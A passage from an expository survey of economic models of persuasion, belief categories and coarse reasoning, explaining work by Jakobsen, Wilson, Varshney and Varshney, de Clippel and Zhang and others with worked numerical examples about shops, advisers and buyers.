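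With three ads, the advertiser uses one to get clicks, one to get purchases and one for everybody else. A third of the customers who see each of the first two ads have no match, and 52.5% of all customers respond. With two ads, the advertiser can get only purchases. The purchase ad can go to the 25% of customers with a strong match and another 12.5% without one. In Aybas and Turkel's solution, 10 points of that 12.5% are customers with a weak match and only 2.5 are customers with no match. The response rate falls to 37.5%, but far fewer people respond to a product that doesn't suit them. In the example, the average customer's payoff is about 56 with two ads and 44 with three.

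Neither scheme is more informative than the other in Blackwell's sense. Customers learn more about what kind of match they have from the three ads, but more about whether they have a match at all from the two ads. A sender with only a few messages can still choose what to be precise about, unlike a sender with a noisy channel.

The example depends on how the advertiser breaks a tie, however. The advertiser could fill all 12.5 points of spare room with customers who have no match and get the same response rate. The average customer would then get only about 31, less than with three ads. Aybas and Turkel note that the tie disappears if the borders between the customer's actions are not parallel to the sides of the belief triangle, but the tilt then determines which scheme the advertiser prefers. A limit on the number of ads is therefore an unreliable way to protect customers.

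If the sender and receiver want the same thing, having fewer messages can only hurt them, and the problem is to choose which states each message covers. In *Coarse Information Design*, Lyu, Suen and Zhang (2024) let the state be any number from 0 to 1, such as an appliance's energy efficiency, and allow at most N messages. The sender's payoff depends only on the receiver's average estimate of the state. If this payoff is convex, so that more information is always better for the sender, the sender does best by dividing the scale into N intervals and reporting which one contains the state.

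Two conditions determine the intervals. First, the receiver's estimate after each message is the average state in that interval, weighted by the prior. Second, each border is the average of the points between the two neighbouring estimates, weighted by the curvature of the payoff, which measures how valuable information is at each point. Suppose all states between 0 and 1 are equally likely and there are two messages. If the payoff is the square of the estimate, its curvature is the same everywhere and the border is at 0.5. If the payoff is the cube, information is more valuable at the top of the scale, so the border rises to about 0.58 and the upper interval is narrower.

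Lyu and colleagues show that the intervals are narrowest around one point and widen on either side of it when the prior density and the curvature are both log-concave (uniform and normal densities are log-concave). Many energy-efficiency labels have a similar pattern. The intervals would look like belief categories to an outside observer, but the receiver is rational and would use an exact number if the sender could supply one.

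### Persuading with irrelevant facts

A sender can exploit a different limit when the receiver lumps situations together. Mullainathan, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2008), in *Coarse Thinking and Persuasion*, begin with a shampoo advertised with the slogan "We put silk in the bottle." The shampoo did contain some silk, but a company spokesman admitted that silk does nothing for hair. They suggest the slogan worked because people think about shampoo and hair together, and silkiness is a good quality in hair.

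In Mullainathan and colleagues' model, the receiver knows which situation they are in but draws conclusions in the same way for every situation in a category. Their estimate of quality is a weighted average of the estimates a Bayesian would make in each situation. Suppose shampoo has a weight of 0.6 in the category and hair 0.4. If "silky" raises the estimated quality of hair by 10 points and that of shampoo by nothing, the buyer's estimate of the shampoo rises by 4 points. Mullainathan and colleagues call this effect *transference*. The company will add silk if doing so costs less than those 4 points are worth. Transference also weakens useful information. A fact that should raise the estimate for shampoo by 10 points, but means nothing for hair, raises it by only 6.

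In the main version of the model, buyers who understand that the company added silk to impress them respond just as strongly as buyers who take the slogan at face value. Both groups are mistaken about what silk means for shampoo, and knowing the company's motives does not correct that mistake.

A coarse receiver, by contrast, would not react to the silk, because a message without information leaves them at their prior. Belief categories distort a receiver's response only when the message is informative.

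*Framing*, as Mullainathan and colleagues use the word, changes which category a situation belongs to. For about forty years, the car-rental company Avis advertised with the slogan "We are number two. We try harder." Many customers already knew that Avis was smaller than Hertz. The slogan gave them no information about its cars, but it encouraged them to think of Avis as an underdog instead of a loser, and so to see its second place as a good sign.

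Framing can also give a sender a reason to hide good news. Mullainathan and colleagues argue that mentioning a mutual fund's past returns leads people to see the fund as an opportunity to get rich, and that this makes it unattractive when the market is falling. Without the returns, the fund looks more like professional advice. In several thousand financial advertisements from two American magazines between 1994 and 2003, the share of stock-fund advertisements that mentioned the fund's own returns tended to rise and fall with recent market returns, with a correlation of more than 0.7.

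T. Rowe Price, the most frequent advertiser in the sample, had many funds that beat the market after the crash, but it still almost stopped reporting returns in its advertisements. This makes it less likely that funds advertised returns less in bad years simply because they had less to boast about. It does not rule that explanation out, since investors may see no good news in a fund that lost less than the market.

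### Choosing how finely the receiver sees the world

Receivers can also lump together states of the world. In *Information Design with Frame Choice* (Evsyukova, Innocenti and Lomys, 2024), the receiver's *frame* is the set of states they can tell apart. The sender decides whether to explain a distinction the receiver has missed and then chooses a signalling scheme.

In the main example, a bank adviser wants a household to take a floating-rate loan. Interest rates will stay low with probability 0.3, rise mildly with probability 0.65 or rise sharply with probability 0.05. Compared with a fixed-rate loan, the household gains 1 from the floating-rate loan if rates stay low, but loses 1 after a mild rise and 10 after a sharp one. The household starts with a coarse frame in which rates are either "low" or "high", and it imagines "high" as a mild rise.

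Evsyukova and colleagues assume that people assign a higher total probability to a possibility after someone has broken it down into parts. The household therefore gives "high" a probability of 0.65 before the adviser explains the difference and 0.70 afterwards.

| | Household knows all three states | Household knows only "low" and "high" |
|---|---|---|
| Floating rate recommended if rates stay low | always | always |
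| Recommended before a mild rise | 6/13 of the time | 7/13 of the time |
| Recommended before a sharp rise | never | always |
| Chance that the household takes the floating rate | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Household's true average gain | 0 | −0.55 |

In the coarse frame, the household believes that the adviser recommends the floating rate 7/13 of the time when rates will be high. It does not know that the adviser always recommends it before a sharp rise. The household expects to break even but loses 0.55 on average. A rational buyer would ignore such advice.

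Requiring the adviser to explain the distinction would help this household, but explanations can also do harm. Suppose another household's idea of "high" mixes a mild rise, with weight 3/4, and a sharp one, with weight 1/4. This household is more afraid of high rates, so it takes the floating-rate loan only 57% of the time. The adviser prefers to explain, because the household then takes the loan 60% of the time, but its true average gain falls from about 0.03 to 0. Evsyukova and colleagues conclude that protecting people may sometimes require a ban on disclosure instead of a duty to disclose. In their own numbers, though, the explanation leaves the cautious household 0.03 worse off and the first household 0.55 better off. If a regulator could not tell the two apart, a ban would make sense only if it expected very few households like the first.

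Wording can also change what people believe before they interpret any message. *Information Design With Large Language Models* combines wording with a signalling scheme. The wording first moves the receiver's belief, perhaps in a way Bayes' rule would not justify, and the scheme then refines that belief.

### Telling the three limits apart

An experimenter could change one thing at a time and watch how the receiver's choices respond.

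| Receiver | Exact scores replace a coarse rating | Receiver gets more time | Sender adds an irrelevant slogan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, but sees few messages | Choices become finer | No change | No change |
| Coarse | No change while scores stay in the same category | Categories may become finer | No change |
| Lumps situations or states together | Error can remain | Depends on what the receiver lumps together | Belief may change |

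For the first test, the experimenter must either make the sender show the exact scores or show them directly. Allowing the sender a richer vocabulary is not enough, because the sender may have no use for it, as with the shop's extra grades. Sun and Zhang find something similar in *Coarse Screening*, where a seller pays to investigate a buyer before setting a price. The seller never needs more than three possible findings about each buyer, however many types of buyer there are.

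Extra time helps a coarse receiver only if the categories come from limited computation. People who use a category border as their standard of proof may apply the same standard after an hour's thought. Time may also reduce transference. Mullainathan and colleagues argue that people rely on it most for "low-involvement" decisions, such as choosing a shampoo, where careful thought is hardly worth the effort. But they cite an experiment in which participants preferred products with an irrelevant feature, such as "alpine class fill" in a down jacket, even after learning that it was irrelevant. However long it had to think, the household would still need someone to explain the possibility of a sharp rise in interest rates, which it had never considered.

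These tests become harder to interpret when one person has several limits at once. Suppose the coarse buyer from the start of this section sees only stars. Exact scores alone would not help, because 0.4 and 0.6 are both "medium" to this buyer. Time to think would not help on its own either, because two stars mean an average of 0.5. The buyer's gain would stay at 8 in both experiments and rise to 11 only if the shop showed exact scores and the buyer used the time to think in finer categories. An experimenter who changed one at a time could wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

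## Why a limited mind might use few categories, and whether people do

Jakobsen takes a person's categories as given. Other researchers have asked which categories would best serve someone who can remember only a few beliefs. When there are two possible states, their answer is usually a set of intervals, much like the buyer's "low", "medium" and "high". The evidence on whether people actually hold beliefs this way is more limited than the theory.

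### A customer with three memory states

In *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (Wilson, 2014), categories arise because memory is limited. Wilson's 2003 version works through the simplest case. Suppose a customer initially thinks a seller is equally likely to be honest or dishonest. Reviews arrive one at a time, and each is right with probability ρ, here 0.6. Before each review, there is a small probability η that the customer must judge whether the seller is honest. The customer earns 1 for a correct judgement and 0 for a wrong one.

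If η is tiny, a Bayesian who keeps a running tally will almost certainly be right in the end. Wilson's customer can't keep a tally. They have N *memory states* and remember nothing except which one they are in. Their strategy consists of a starting point, a rule for moving after each review, and a decision for each memory state. The belief that belongs to memory state i is

π(i) = h(i) / (h(i) + d(i)),

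where h(i) is the probability that an honest seller's customer is in that memory state when the time comes to decide, and d(i) is the same probability for a dishonest seller.

Wilson shows that when η is close to zero, the customer should move up one memory state after a favourable review and down one after an unfavourable one. In the highest and lowest states, however, the customer should ignore almost all contrary reviews.

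With three such memory states, "low", "medium" and "high", a customer who started in "medium" and never left "low" or "high" would always follow the first review and be right 60% of the time. Occasionally leaving "low" and "high" improves on this. If the seller is honest, the customer moves from "medium" to "high" 1.5 times as often as to "low", and leaves "low" 1.5 times as readily as "high", because favourable reviews are more common. In the long run the customer spends 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as long in "high" as in "low", and is right 69% of the time. The customer must leave "low" and "high" only rarely, because a decision made in "medium" is a coin toss.

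In general, the chance of being right approaches 1 / (1 + ((1 − ρ)/ρ)^(N − 1)) as η goes to zero.

| Memory states | Beliefs the customer can hold | Chance of being right | Chance if they never leave the ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.31, 0.50, 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.16, 0.31, 0.50, 0.69, 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 0.08, 0.16, 0.31, 0.50, 0.69, 0.84, 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

A customer with finite memory never becomes certain, no matter how many reviews arrive. In a supplement to the 2014 article, Wilson proves that an extra memory state strictly raises the payoff under a stated condition.

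The intervals come from the way the customer chooses where to move. Each memory state j offers an expected future payoff of H(j) if the seller is honest and D(j) if not. After a review, the customer has some interim belief p and picks the memory state with the highest value of

p H(j) + (1 − p) D(j).

This is a straight line in p for each memory state, so each memory state is best over a single interval of p, just as each action was for the shop's buyer.

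Jakobsen points out that Wilson's best strategy is a case of coarse updating, repeated after every message. But the borders between categories in Wilson's model depend on the number of memory states, the reliability of the reviews and the stakes, while in Jakobsen's model they are personal traits that none of these change. Jakobsen's model also covers people who are exactly Bayesian over a whole range of beliefs, which is impossible with a finite memory.

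### What limited memory does to later evidence

The best long-run strategy can look irrational over a short series of messages. Suppose two customers each have four memory states, corresponding to beliefs of 0.23, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.77. One starts at 0.40 and the other at 0.60, and both read an unfavourable review followed by two favourable ones. The customer who started at 0.40 drops to 0.23 and will probably stay there, ignoring the favourable reviews. The customer who started at 0.60 drops to 0.40 and then climbs to 0.77. Their beliefs end up further apart after the same reviews, although a Bayesian would have become slightly more favourable from either starting point.

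Wilson relates this to a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same studies and each side became more convinced of its own view. In Wilson's model, people who make good use of a poor memory can polarize in this way, but the experiment does not show that the participants held their beliefs in only a few categories.

Some reviews may also be stronger evidence than others. Wilson finds that when η is small enough, the customer ignores every kind of message except the two that give the strongest evidence, one in each direction. If those were five-star and one-star reviews, a customer expecting a long series of reviews would ignore all the others.

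This account of categories suits opinions that people form from many messages, such as how much to trust a recommender system. It is less convincing when the system rates a single product at 62%, since the buyer can read that number and act on it at once.

### What a referee should remember about players

Varshney and Varshney (2008), in *Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Hypothesis Testing*, study how a decision-maker limited to a few categories should choose them. In their example, a referee sees each play imperfectly. Players foul at different rates, so the best call depends on both what the referee saw and how often that player fouls, but the referee can remember only K categories of player.

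Let p be a player's true foul rate and a the rate on which the referee acts. M(a) is the share of fouls that the referee then misses, and F(a) is the share of clean plays that the referee wrongly calls as fouls. If both mistakes cost 1, the average cost for this player is

p M(a) + (1 − p) F(a).

The referee minimises this cost by acting on the true rate, a = p. The *Bayes risk error* of using a instead of p is the extra cost:

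d(p, a) = [p M(a) + (1 − p) F(a)] − [p M(p) + (1 − p) F(p)].

It is zero when a equals p and positive otherwise. The best set of categories minimises its average over all players and must satisfy two conditions.

The *nearest-neighbour condition* fixes the borders. Each player should go to the representative rate with the smaller error. For a given a, the cost is a straight line in p, so the border between neighbouring rates a₁ and a₂ lies where their lines cross:

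b = [F(a₂) − F(a₁)] / ([F(a₂) − F(a₁)] + [M(a₁) − M(a₂)]).

Under the *centroid condition*, each category's representative rate is the average rate of the players in it. The referee should act on that average because the loss is linear in p, so the average loss over a category equals the loss for a player with the category's average rate.

In one of Varshney and Varshney's examples, all foul rates from 0 to 1 are equally common. The referee's impression of a play is a number that averages 0 for clean plays and 1 for fouls, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. Two categories could have representative rates of 0.25 and 0.75. A referee who acts on 0.25 misses 72.5% of fouls and wrongly penalises 5.5% of clean plays. A referee who acts on 0.75 misses 5.5% of fouls and wrongly penalises 72.5% of clean plays. Each error rate differs by 0.67 between the two categories, so the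 border formula gives 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.67) = 0.5. The average rates on the two sides of 0.5 are 0.25 and 0.75, so both conditions hold.

| The referee's knowledge of players | Share of wrong calls |
|---|---|
| One category | 30.9% |
| Two categories | 22.3% |
| Three equal categories | 20.9% |
| Every player's exact rate | 19.9% |

Two categories thus give nearly four-fifths of the benefit of knowing every player's exact rate. If each extra category takes effort, a person might reasonably stop at two. With three or four categories, the best representative rates are somewhat closer to 0.5 than equally spaced rates would be, because the loss from using a wrong rate rises fastest around the middle. If one mistake is worse than the other, the best rates shift again.

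But using categories leads to more wrong calls on players near a border between them. The referee makes the wrong call on 35.7% of plays by a player with a foul rate of 0.45, compared with 30.5% if the referee knew the exact rate. For a player with a rate of 0.25, the categories cause no additional wrong calls.

The referee needs more than one category only because more evidence is coming. Someone who has all the evidence and must choose once between two actions loses nothing by using two categories, as long as the border between them is at the threshold where the better action changes. The shop's buyer could make a single purchase decision using only "buy" and "don't buy". A third category is useful if the buyer will learn more, or will use the same belief for decisions with different thresholds.

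The referee also differs from a coarse receiver by sorting players before the play, rather than sorting the final belief. The referee then applies Bayes' rule exactly to what they see, so their final belief can take any value.

In Mullainathan's model, too, the representative beliefs determine the borders between categories. But people in that model choose a category by how well it fits, not by how harmful mistakes would be, so a category can exclude its own representative belief, as Jakobsen notes. The nearest-neighbour condition rules this out, because using a belief to represent itself causes no error.

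Varshney and Varshney also consider a referee who sorts two groups of players separately but has a fixed total number of categories. Average errors are lowest if the referee uses more categories for the group they meet more often, even when foul rates are distributed identically in both groups. The referee then makes wrong calls more often for players in the other group. Varshney and Varshney connect this result to the finding that people recognise faces of their own race better, and to studies in which basketball referees called more fouls on players of another race. They acknowledge that the foul statistics are weak support for the model, because nobody knows which calls were correct. A higher rate of fouls called could mean more false calls or fewer missed fouls.

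### Summaries that nobody could improve

The referee's best categories depend on a particular decision. In *Bins* (November 2026), Whitmeyer asks which categories make sense for someone who does not yet know what decisions they will face. A source of information produces Bayesian posteriors. A *summary* sorts them into at most k bins and replaces each posterior with the average of its bin. Whitmeyer calls a summary *maximal* if no other summary with k bins is at least as good for every decision and better for some.

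Suppose equal numbers of products have scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and the buyer can sort them into only two bins. Putting 0.1 with 0.6 and 0.4 with 0.9 gives bin averages of 0.35 and 0.65. Putting 0.1 with 0.4 and 0.6 with 0.9 gives 0.25 and 0.75. The second arrangement is at least as good for any decision, because the buyer's two beliefs are further apart while the overall average and the bin sizes are the same. At the shop's threshold of 0.5, for instance, the average gain per product bought rises from 0.3 to 0.5.

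With two states, the argument implies that the bins are intervals. With three or more, Whitmeyer finds that the bins must be convex and must also form a *hierarchical power diagram*. In an ordinary power diagram, each bin has a score that is a linear function of the posterior, and each posterior belongs to the bin with the highest score. This is how a person would choose among actions. A hierarchical diagram then divides some of those regions again, using new scores inside each. A buyer might first separate products that are probably faulty from the rest and then divide only the rest into probably good and probably mediocre products. Whitmeyer compares this with shopping sites that divide children's books into smaller and smaller topics.

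The proof shows how to improve any set of k bins that does not form a hierarchical power diagram. The summary such bins produce could also come from tossing a coin between two different ways of sorting. Where the two ways disagree, identical posteriors sometimes go to one bin and sometimes to another. Sorting those posteriors more sharply, while keeping each bin as full as before, moves the bins' averages apart and makes the summary more informative. If the bins form a hierarchical power diagram and all k are in use, only an extra bin can improve on them, and one is always enough. The theorem assumes that posteriors are spread out smoothly enough that none of the dividing lines contains a positive share of them.

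Whitmeyer's result gives a reason for the convexity in Jakobsen's definition, but it helps little in predicting a particular person's categories. With two states, any division into k intervals is maximal, so borders at 0.01 and 0.02 qualify as well as borders at 1/3 and 2/3. Working out which borders would suit a person's life requires assumptions about the decisions they expect to face.

The result also conflicts with Jakobsen's definition over representative beliefs. In an efficient summary, each representative belief is the average of its bin, so together they average to the prior. The coarse buyer in the star-rating example acted on 0.3 for products whose average score was 0.1, a bigger mistake than limited memory requires. Jakobsen also requires the prior to be one of the representative beliefs, but with exactly two bins, the averages must lie on either side of the prior, so neither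 can equal it. An efficient mind with two categories would therefore not be a coarse receiver in Jakobsen's sense.

Limited memory may not be the only reason people use coarse categories. Work by Al-Najjar and Pai suggests that people might choose coarse rules to avoid over-fitting, which means treating accidents in a small sample as real patterns. How fine the rule should be then depends on the amount of data, and higher stakes may justify a coarser one. If so, people may not always switch to finer categories when a decision is important.

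### Experiments with two judgements in a row

Whitmeyer cites experiments on visual memory in which participants used categories more when they had more items to remember, and recalled colours as closer to the centre of a colour category than they were. In other experiments Whitmeyer cites, people classified objects less accurately when they had more categories to tell apart. These results show that categories can save effort, but they concern colours and objects, and beliefs about probabilities may work differently.

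*Discrete confidence levels revealed by sequential decisions* (Lisi, Mongillo and colleagues, 2020) addresses the question more directly. In many studies, people rate their confidence on a scale, which makes it hard to tell whether their beliefs are coarse or only their answers are. Lisi and colleagues instead had participants make two judgements in a row, and made the correct answer to the second depend on whether the first was correct.

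*Confidence Levels During Perceptual Decision-Making Are Discrete* (Gorea, Lisi and Mongillo, 2016), an early version of the project, shows how this works. Participants first judged whether a signal was above or below a reference value. They knew that the next signal would be above the reference value if they were right and below it if they were wrong. Someone who was 90% sure of their first answer should therefore have gone into the second judgement giving "above" a probability of 0.9, and someone who was 60% sure should have given it 0.6.

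The participant is in the same position as Varshney and Varshney's referee, because their confidence in the first answer serves as the prior for the second. The amount of evidence an ideal participant needed to answer "above" would fall smoothly as their confidence in the first answer rose. A participant with only "high" and "low" confidence would have just two standards of evidence.

In the 2016 study, a model with two or three confidence levels predicted the nine participants' choices better than the Bayesian model did. A 2017 preprint by Lisi, Mongillo and Gorea reported that people could distinguish two, and at most four, levels of confidence. The published 2020 article found that participants used their confidence to improve the second judgement but fell short of the Bayesian strategy, and that a model with a few discrete levels explained their choices better.

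Lisi's account of the project, *A compressed representation of confidence guides choices in sequential decisions*, reports that a single distinction between high and low confidence was enough to explain how participants used their confidence. Lisi also recalls that the team found a flaw during late revisions, while preparing its data and code for release, and had to collect more data. The figures from 2016 and 2017 predate that correction, so the published article deserves more weight than they do.

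This is the most direct evidence here for discrete beliefs, and it doesn't rest on ratings, so rounding on a rating scale can't explain it. However, participants who used their confidence smoothly but too cautiously would also depart from the Bayesian model, so that model's failure alone doesn't establish that confidence comes in levels. Participants were also judging their own perception. A buyer who reads "62% likely to be good" doesn't have to work out a probability from a fleeting impression, and might make finer distinctions.

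### Four hundred workers and two urns

In *On the Bayesian Rational Assumption in Information Design*, Tang and Ho (2021) tested receivers in a persuasion problem much like the shop's. They recruited 400 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked each 20 questions. In each question, the computer chose urn X or urn Y with known probabilities and drew a ball from it. Workers knew the share of red and blue balls in each urn, saw the colour of the ball and guessed which urn it came from. They were paid $0.50 for taking part and $0.03 for each correct guess.

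The urns act as a signalling scheme, and a red ball serves as a recommendation. The prior probability of urn X was 0.4 for 199 workers and 0.2 for the other 201. Tang and Ho chose the contents of the urns so that a red ball produced Bayesian posteriors from 0.2 to 0.9, in steps of 0.1, in both groups. For example, with a prior of 0.4 and only red balls in urn X, a red ball gives a posterior of 0.5 if urn Y is 67% red and 0.7 if urn Y is 29% red.

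The share of workers choosing X increased gradually as the posterior rose, in an S-shaped curve, and the two groups responded differently to the same posteriors. Bayesian workers who wanted to be right as often as possible would all have switched from Y to X at a posterior of 0.5, whatever the prior.

Tang and Ho fitted a model with three departures from the standard receiver. Workers' beliefs lie between the Bayesian posterior and some reference belief, their choices are partly random, and a fraction of them simply guess. Leaving out the guessers and the distorted beliefs, the probability of choosing X at posterior μ is

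1 / (1 + exp(−β(2μ − 1))),

where a larger β means more consistent choices. They checked the full model on data that they had held back from the fitting. Its squared error was 0.051 for the low prior and 0.042 for the high prior, compared with 0.123 in both cases for a model in which everyone who wasn't guessing was a rational Bayesian.

The difference affects which posterior a sender should aim for. Suppose β is 3.5 and the prior is 0.4. A sender who aims for a posterior of 0.5 after a red ball, and 0 otherwise, gets X chosen about 41% of the time. Aiming for 0.7 makes red balls rarer but more convincing, and raises the figure to 47%. In Tang and Ho's data for the high prior, the best posterior to aim for was also between 0.6 and 0.7, whereas under the standard theory it is 0.5.

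These results are strong evidence against the standard receiver, but they can't show whether people use categories. A coarse receiver with only two options switches once, at a category border. If a fifth of the workers switched at each of 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75, the share choosing X would rise by 20 points at every step from 0.4 to 0.8. The curve would look smooth even though every worker's belief jumped.

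The difference between the two groups doesn't settle the question either. It counts against Bayesian updating with random choice, because workers who behaved that way would respond only to the posterior. But a coarse receiver's prior is one of their representative beliefs, so workers with priors of 0.2 and 0.4 may have different categories. Smooth underreaction would also explain the difference, if workers' beliefs stay too close to their prior. Tang and Ho also warn that almost all of their questions used an urn X with only red balls, and that presenting the same evidence in other ways might produce different behaviour.

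### Telling categories from their rivals

A person who gives a coarse answer may still have a precise belief. Someone who thinks the probability is 0.62 may say "about 60%" or "fairly likely" because that is how people talk. Other explanations are that people perceive the evidence with random errors, or that they are conservative and move only part of the way towards the Bayesian posterior, however small the change in evidence.

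Jakobsen's prediction that nearby messages produce the same belief can help separate these explanations. Suppose an experimenter shows one person many messages in random order and returns to each posterior several times. The table gives the resulting beliefs for a prior of 0.3. The coarse receiver has the usual three categories, with borders at 1/3 and 2/3, and the conservative person moves half of the way from the prior to the posterior.

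| Explanation | Posterior 0.40 | Posterior 0.50 | Posterior 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fine belief, rounded answer | says "about half", acts on 0.40 | says "about half", acts on 0.50 | says "about half", acts on 0.60 |
| Noisy perception | varies around 0.40 | varies around 0.50 | varies around 0.60 |
| Smooth conservatism | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Conservatism is the easiest to rule out. A conservative person never overshoots the evidence, but the coarse receiver does when the posterior is 0.40. The message with a posterior of exactly 0.50 is a further check. Someone who answers 0.50 to both weaker and stronger evidence should also answer 0.50 to this message, whereas a conservative person would answer 0.40.

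To rule out the possibility that people are only rounding their answers, an experimenter has to observe their choices. Suppose a product is worth 1 if it is good and nothing if it is bad, and the experimenter offers it at a price of 0.47. A person with a fine belief will refuse when the posterior is 0.40 and accept when it is 0.60, even if they describe both as "about half". The coarse receiver acts on 0.50 and accepts both times. By repeating the offer at other prices, the experimenter could infer the person's belief without asking for it. The prices should not be round numbers, because people might round those as well.

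Noise is harder to distinguish from coarse categories, because a coarse receiver's perception may also be noisy. Near a border, such a person will sometimes land in one category and sometimes in the next. At a posterior of 2/3, someone who lands in "medium" half the time and "high" the other half acts on 0.50 or 0.83, which averages about 0.67, almost exactly the Bayesian answer. But the individual responses form two separate clusters, while noisy perception of a fine belief gives a single cluster around 0.67. Displaying the probability as a number would remove much of the perceptual noise and bring the experiment closer to what an AI adviser's users see.

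The experimenter would need to test probabilities across most of the range from 0 to 1, because someone who responds to small differences between 0.4 and 0.6 may still treat everything above 0.9 as "certain". Tang and Ho's design is too coarse for this because its posteriors are a tenth apart and each question has two possible answers and is repeated only two or three times. Lisi and colleagues' two-step judgements avoid rounded answers and could be adapted by telling participants the probability that their first answer was right.

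Even a clear result might apply only to the task that produced it. According to *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?*, a philosophy paper, an increasingly popular view holds that people have both *credences*, which represent degrees of uncertainty, and *outright beliefs*, which leave probability out. On that view, a buyer could have a credence of 0.62 that a product is good and also simply believe that it is good. If outright beliefs serve to simplify reasoning, the buyer might use the credence when haggling over a price and the outright belief when deciding quickly whether to click.

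## How categories change the sender's best strategy

With a rational buyer, the shop does best by recommending as many bad products as it can while keeping the buyer's belief at the action threshold. A coarse buyer also has an action threshold, but can hold only a few beliefs, and might not be able to hold one exactly at the threshold. The shop therefore needs to know which categories lead this buyer to a purchase and where those categories begin. It can then find its best scheme with the same graphical method as before.

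### The same method with a different curve

*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020; published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, 2022) studies a sender who uses Bayes' rule and a receiver who may not. De Clippel and Zhang assume that the receiver's belief depends only on the Bayesian posterior, through a *distortion function* D. After a message with posterior b, the receiver adopts the belief D(b), whatever other messages the scheme contains.

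Bayes plausibility is still the only constraint on the Bayesian posteriors. What changes is the payoff curve. If v(a, ω) is the sender's payoff from action a in state ω, and a(D(b)) is the action the receiver takes at belief D(b), the sender's average payoff at posterior b is

V(b) = Σ b(ω) v(a(D(b)), ω),

where the sum runs over the states. The receiver's belief determines the action, while the Bayesian posterior determines how often each state occurs. De Clippel and Zhang show that the best the sender can do is the height of the concavification of V at the prior. For the shop, V(b) is 1 if a buyer with belief D(b) buys and 0 otherwise.

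The horizontal axis of the graph must remain the Bayesian posterior, because a coarse buyer's own beliefs need not average to the prior, and a string pulled over a graph of those beliefs would give the wrong answer. If D gives every posterior a different belief, the sender can reverse it and restate the constraint in terms of the receiver's beliefs. With categories, D can't be reversed, since a belief of 0.5 may have come from any posterior between 1/3 and 2/3, but the result doesn't require D to be reversible.

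A receiver has a distortion function exactly when they satisfy the Homogeneity axiom, so every coarse receiver has one, a connection Jakobsen notes. For the three-category buyer, D is a step function with steps at 0.3, 0.5 and 5/6. People who move only part of the way to the Bayesian posterior also have one, as do people who give the prior too little weight. The method doesn't cover someone who stops listening when a scheme has too many messages, or Noor and Yang's recipient, who distrusts rare texts, because in both cases the same posterior can lead to different beliefs.

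Some receivers react even to a message that contains no information. For example, a customer who likes a brand may treat an uninformative advertisement as good news. De Clippel and Zhang therefore compare the sender's best scheme with sending nothing. For a coarse receiver, an uninformative message is equivalent to silence, because the prior is one of the representative beliefs.

### Aiming at category borders

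Suppose a good product is worth 1 to the buyer and a bad one is worth nothing, so the action threshold equals the price. We can then see how the categories matter by comparing the shop's sales at different prices. The prior is still 0.3, and the buyer has the usual categories. The buyer treats any belief below 1/3 as 0.3 ("low"), any belief from 1/3 up to 2/3 as 0.5 ("medium"), and any belief of 2/3 or more as 5/6 ("high").

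| Action threshold | Posterior to aim for, rational buyer | Chance of a sale, rational buyer | Posterior to aim for, coarse buyer | Chance of a sale, coarse buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 1/3 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 2/3 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.33 | none | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.4, the coarse buyer buys anything in the medium category, because the category's representative belief is 0.5. The shop only has to raise the posterior to 1/3. Out of 100 products, the shop can recommend all 30 good ones and 60 of the 70 bad ones, and the buyer takes all 90. The buyer acts as if half were good, though only a third are. A rational buyer would accept no more than 45 bad products alongside the 30 good ones.

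When the threshold for buying is 0.6, a posterior of 0.6 would convince a rational buyer, but the coarse buyer puts it in the medium category, treats it as 0.5, and refuses. To make a sale, the shop has to raise the buyer's belief to the high category, so at least two-thirds of the products it recommends must be good. It can therefore recommend only 15 bad products along with the 30 good ones, compared with 20 for a rational buyer.

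When buying requires a belief of at least 0.9 that the product is good, the coarse buyer never buys, because even proof raises their belief only to 5/6. A rational buyer would buy the 30 good products and three or four bad ones. The categories therefore lose the shop even the sales that an entirely honest recommender could have made to a rational buyer.

For any threshold t above the prior p, the rule for this buyer is

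highest chance of a sale = p / c,

where c is the lower border of the lowest category whose representative belief is at least t. If there is no such category, the chance is zero. The action threshold determines which category the shop needs, but not where within it the shop should aim.

A shop that mistook this buyer for a rational one would try to raise the buyer's belief exactly to the action threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, the buyer would still buy, but the shop would recommend only 75 products instead of 90. With a threshold of 0.6, the shop would lose every sale, because all its recommendations would leave the buyer's belief in the medium category.

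Under this rule, a slight change in price can also change sales sharply. At a price of exactly 0.5, which is the buyer's representative belief for "medium", the shop sells with probability 0.9. At 0.51, the buyer's belief must be in the high category for the shop to sell, and the probability drops to 0.45. With a rational buyer, it would fall only from 0.60 to 0.59.

If the shop can choose its price and has negligible costs, it should therefore set the price equal to a representative belief. It earns 0.45 per visitor at a price of 0.5, and 0.375 at a price of 5/6. If buyers are rational, it earns 0.3 per visitor at any price between 0.3 and 1, because the chance of a sale is 0.3 divided by the price. The average product is also worth 0.3, so a coarse buyer who pays 0.45 on average loses money.

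### Moving a border instead of a posterior

A seller can also try to change the categories, much as Jakobsen's jurors argue about where "reasonable doubt" begins. The formula p/c gives the value of such arguments to the seller.

At a price of 0.6, a salesperson could raise the best chance of a sale from 0.45 to 0.5 by convincing the buyer to count every posterior of 0.6 or above as "high". At a price of 0.9, moving the borders between categories would not help, because none of the buyer's representative beliefs is high enough. The salesperson would have to introduce a new category. If the buyer treated posteriors of 0.9 and above as "practically certain", with a representative belief of 0.95, the best chance of a sale would rise from zero to a third.

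Jakobsen's model doesn't explain how easily a seller could do this, so these calculations show only what the shop would gain if it succeeded.

### When the shop can approach the best result but not reach it

So far, a posterior of exactly 1/3 has counted as "medium" because each category has included its lower border. If a buyer counted it as "low" instead, the scheme that recommends 30 good products and 60 bad ones would sell nothing at a price of 0.4. If the shop recommended one fewer bad product, the posterior would rise to 30/89, or about 0.337, and the buyer would buy all 89.

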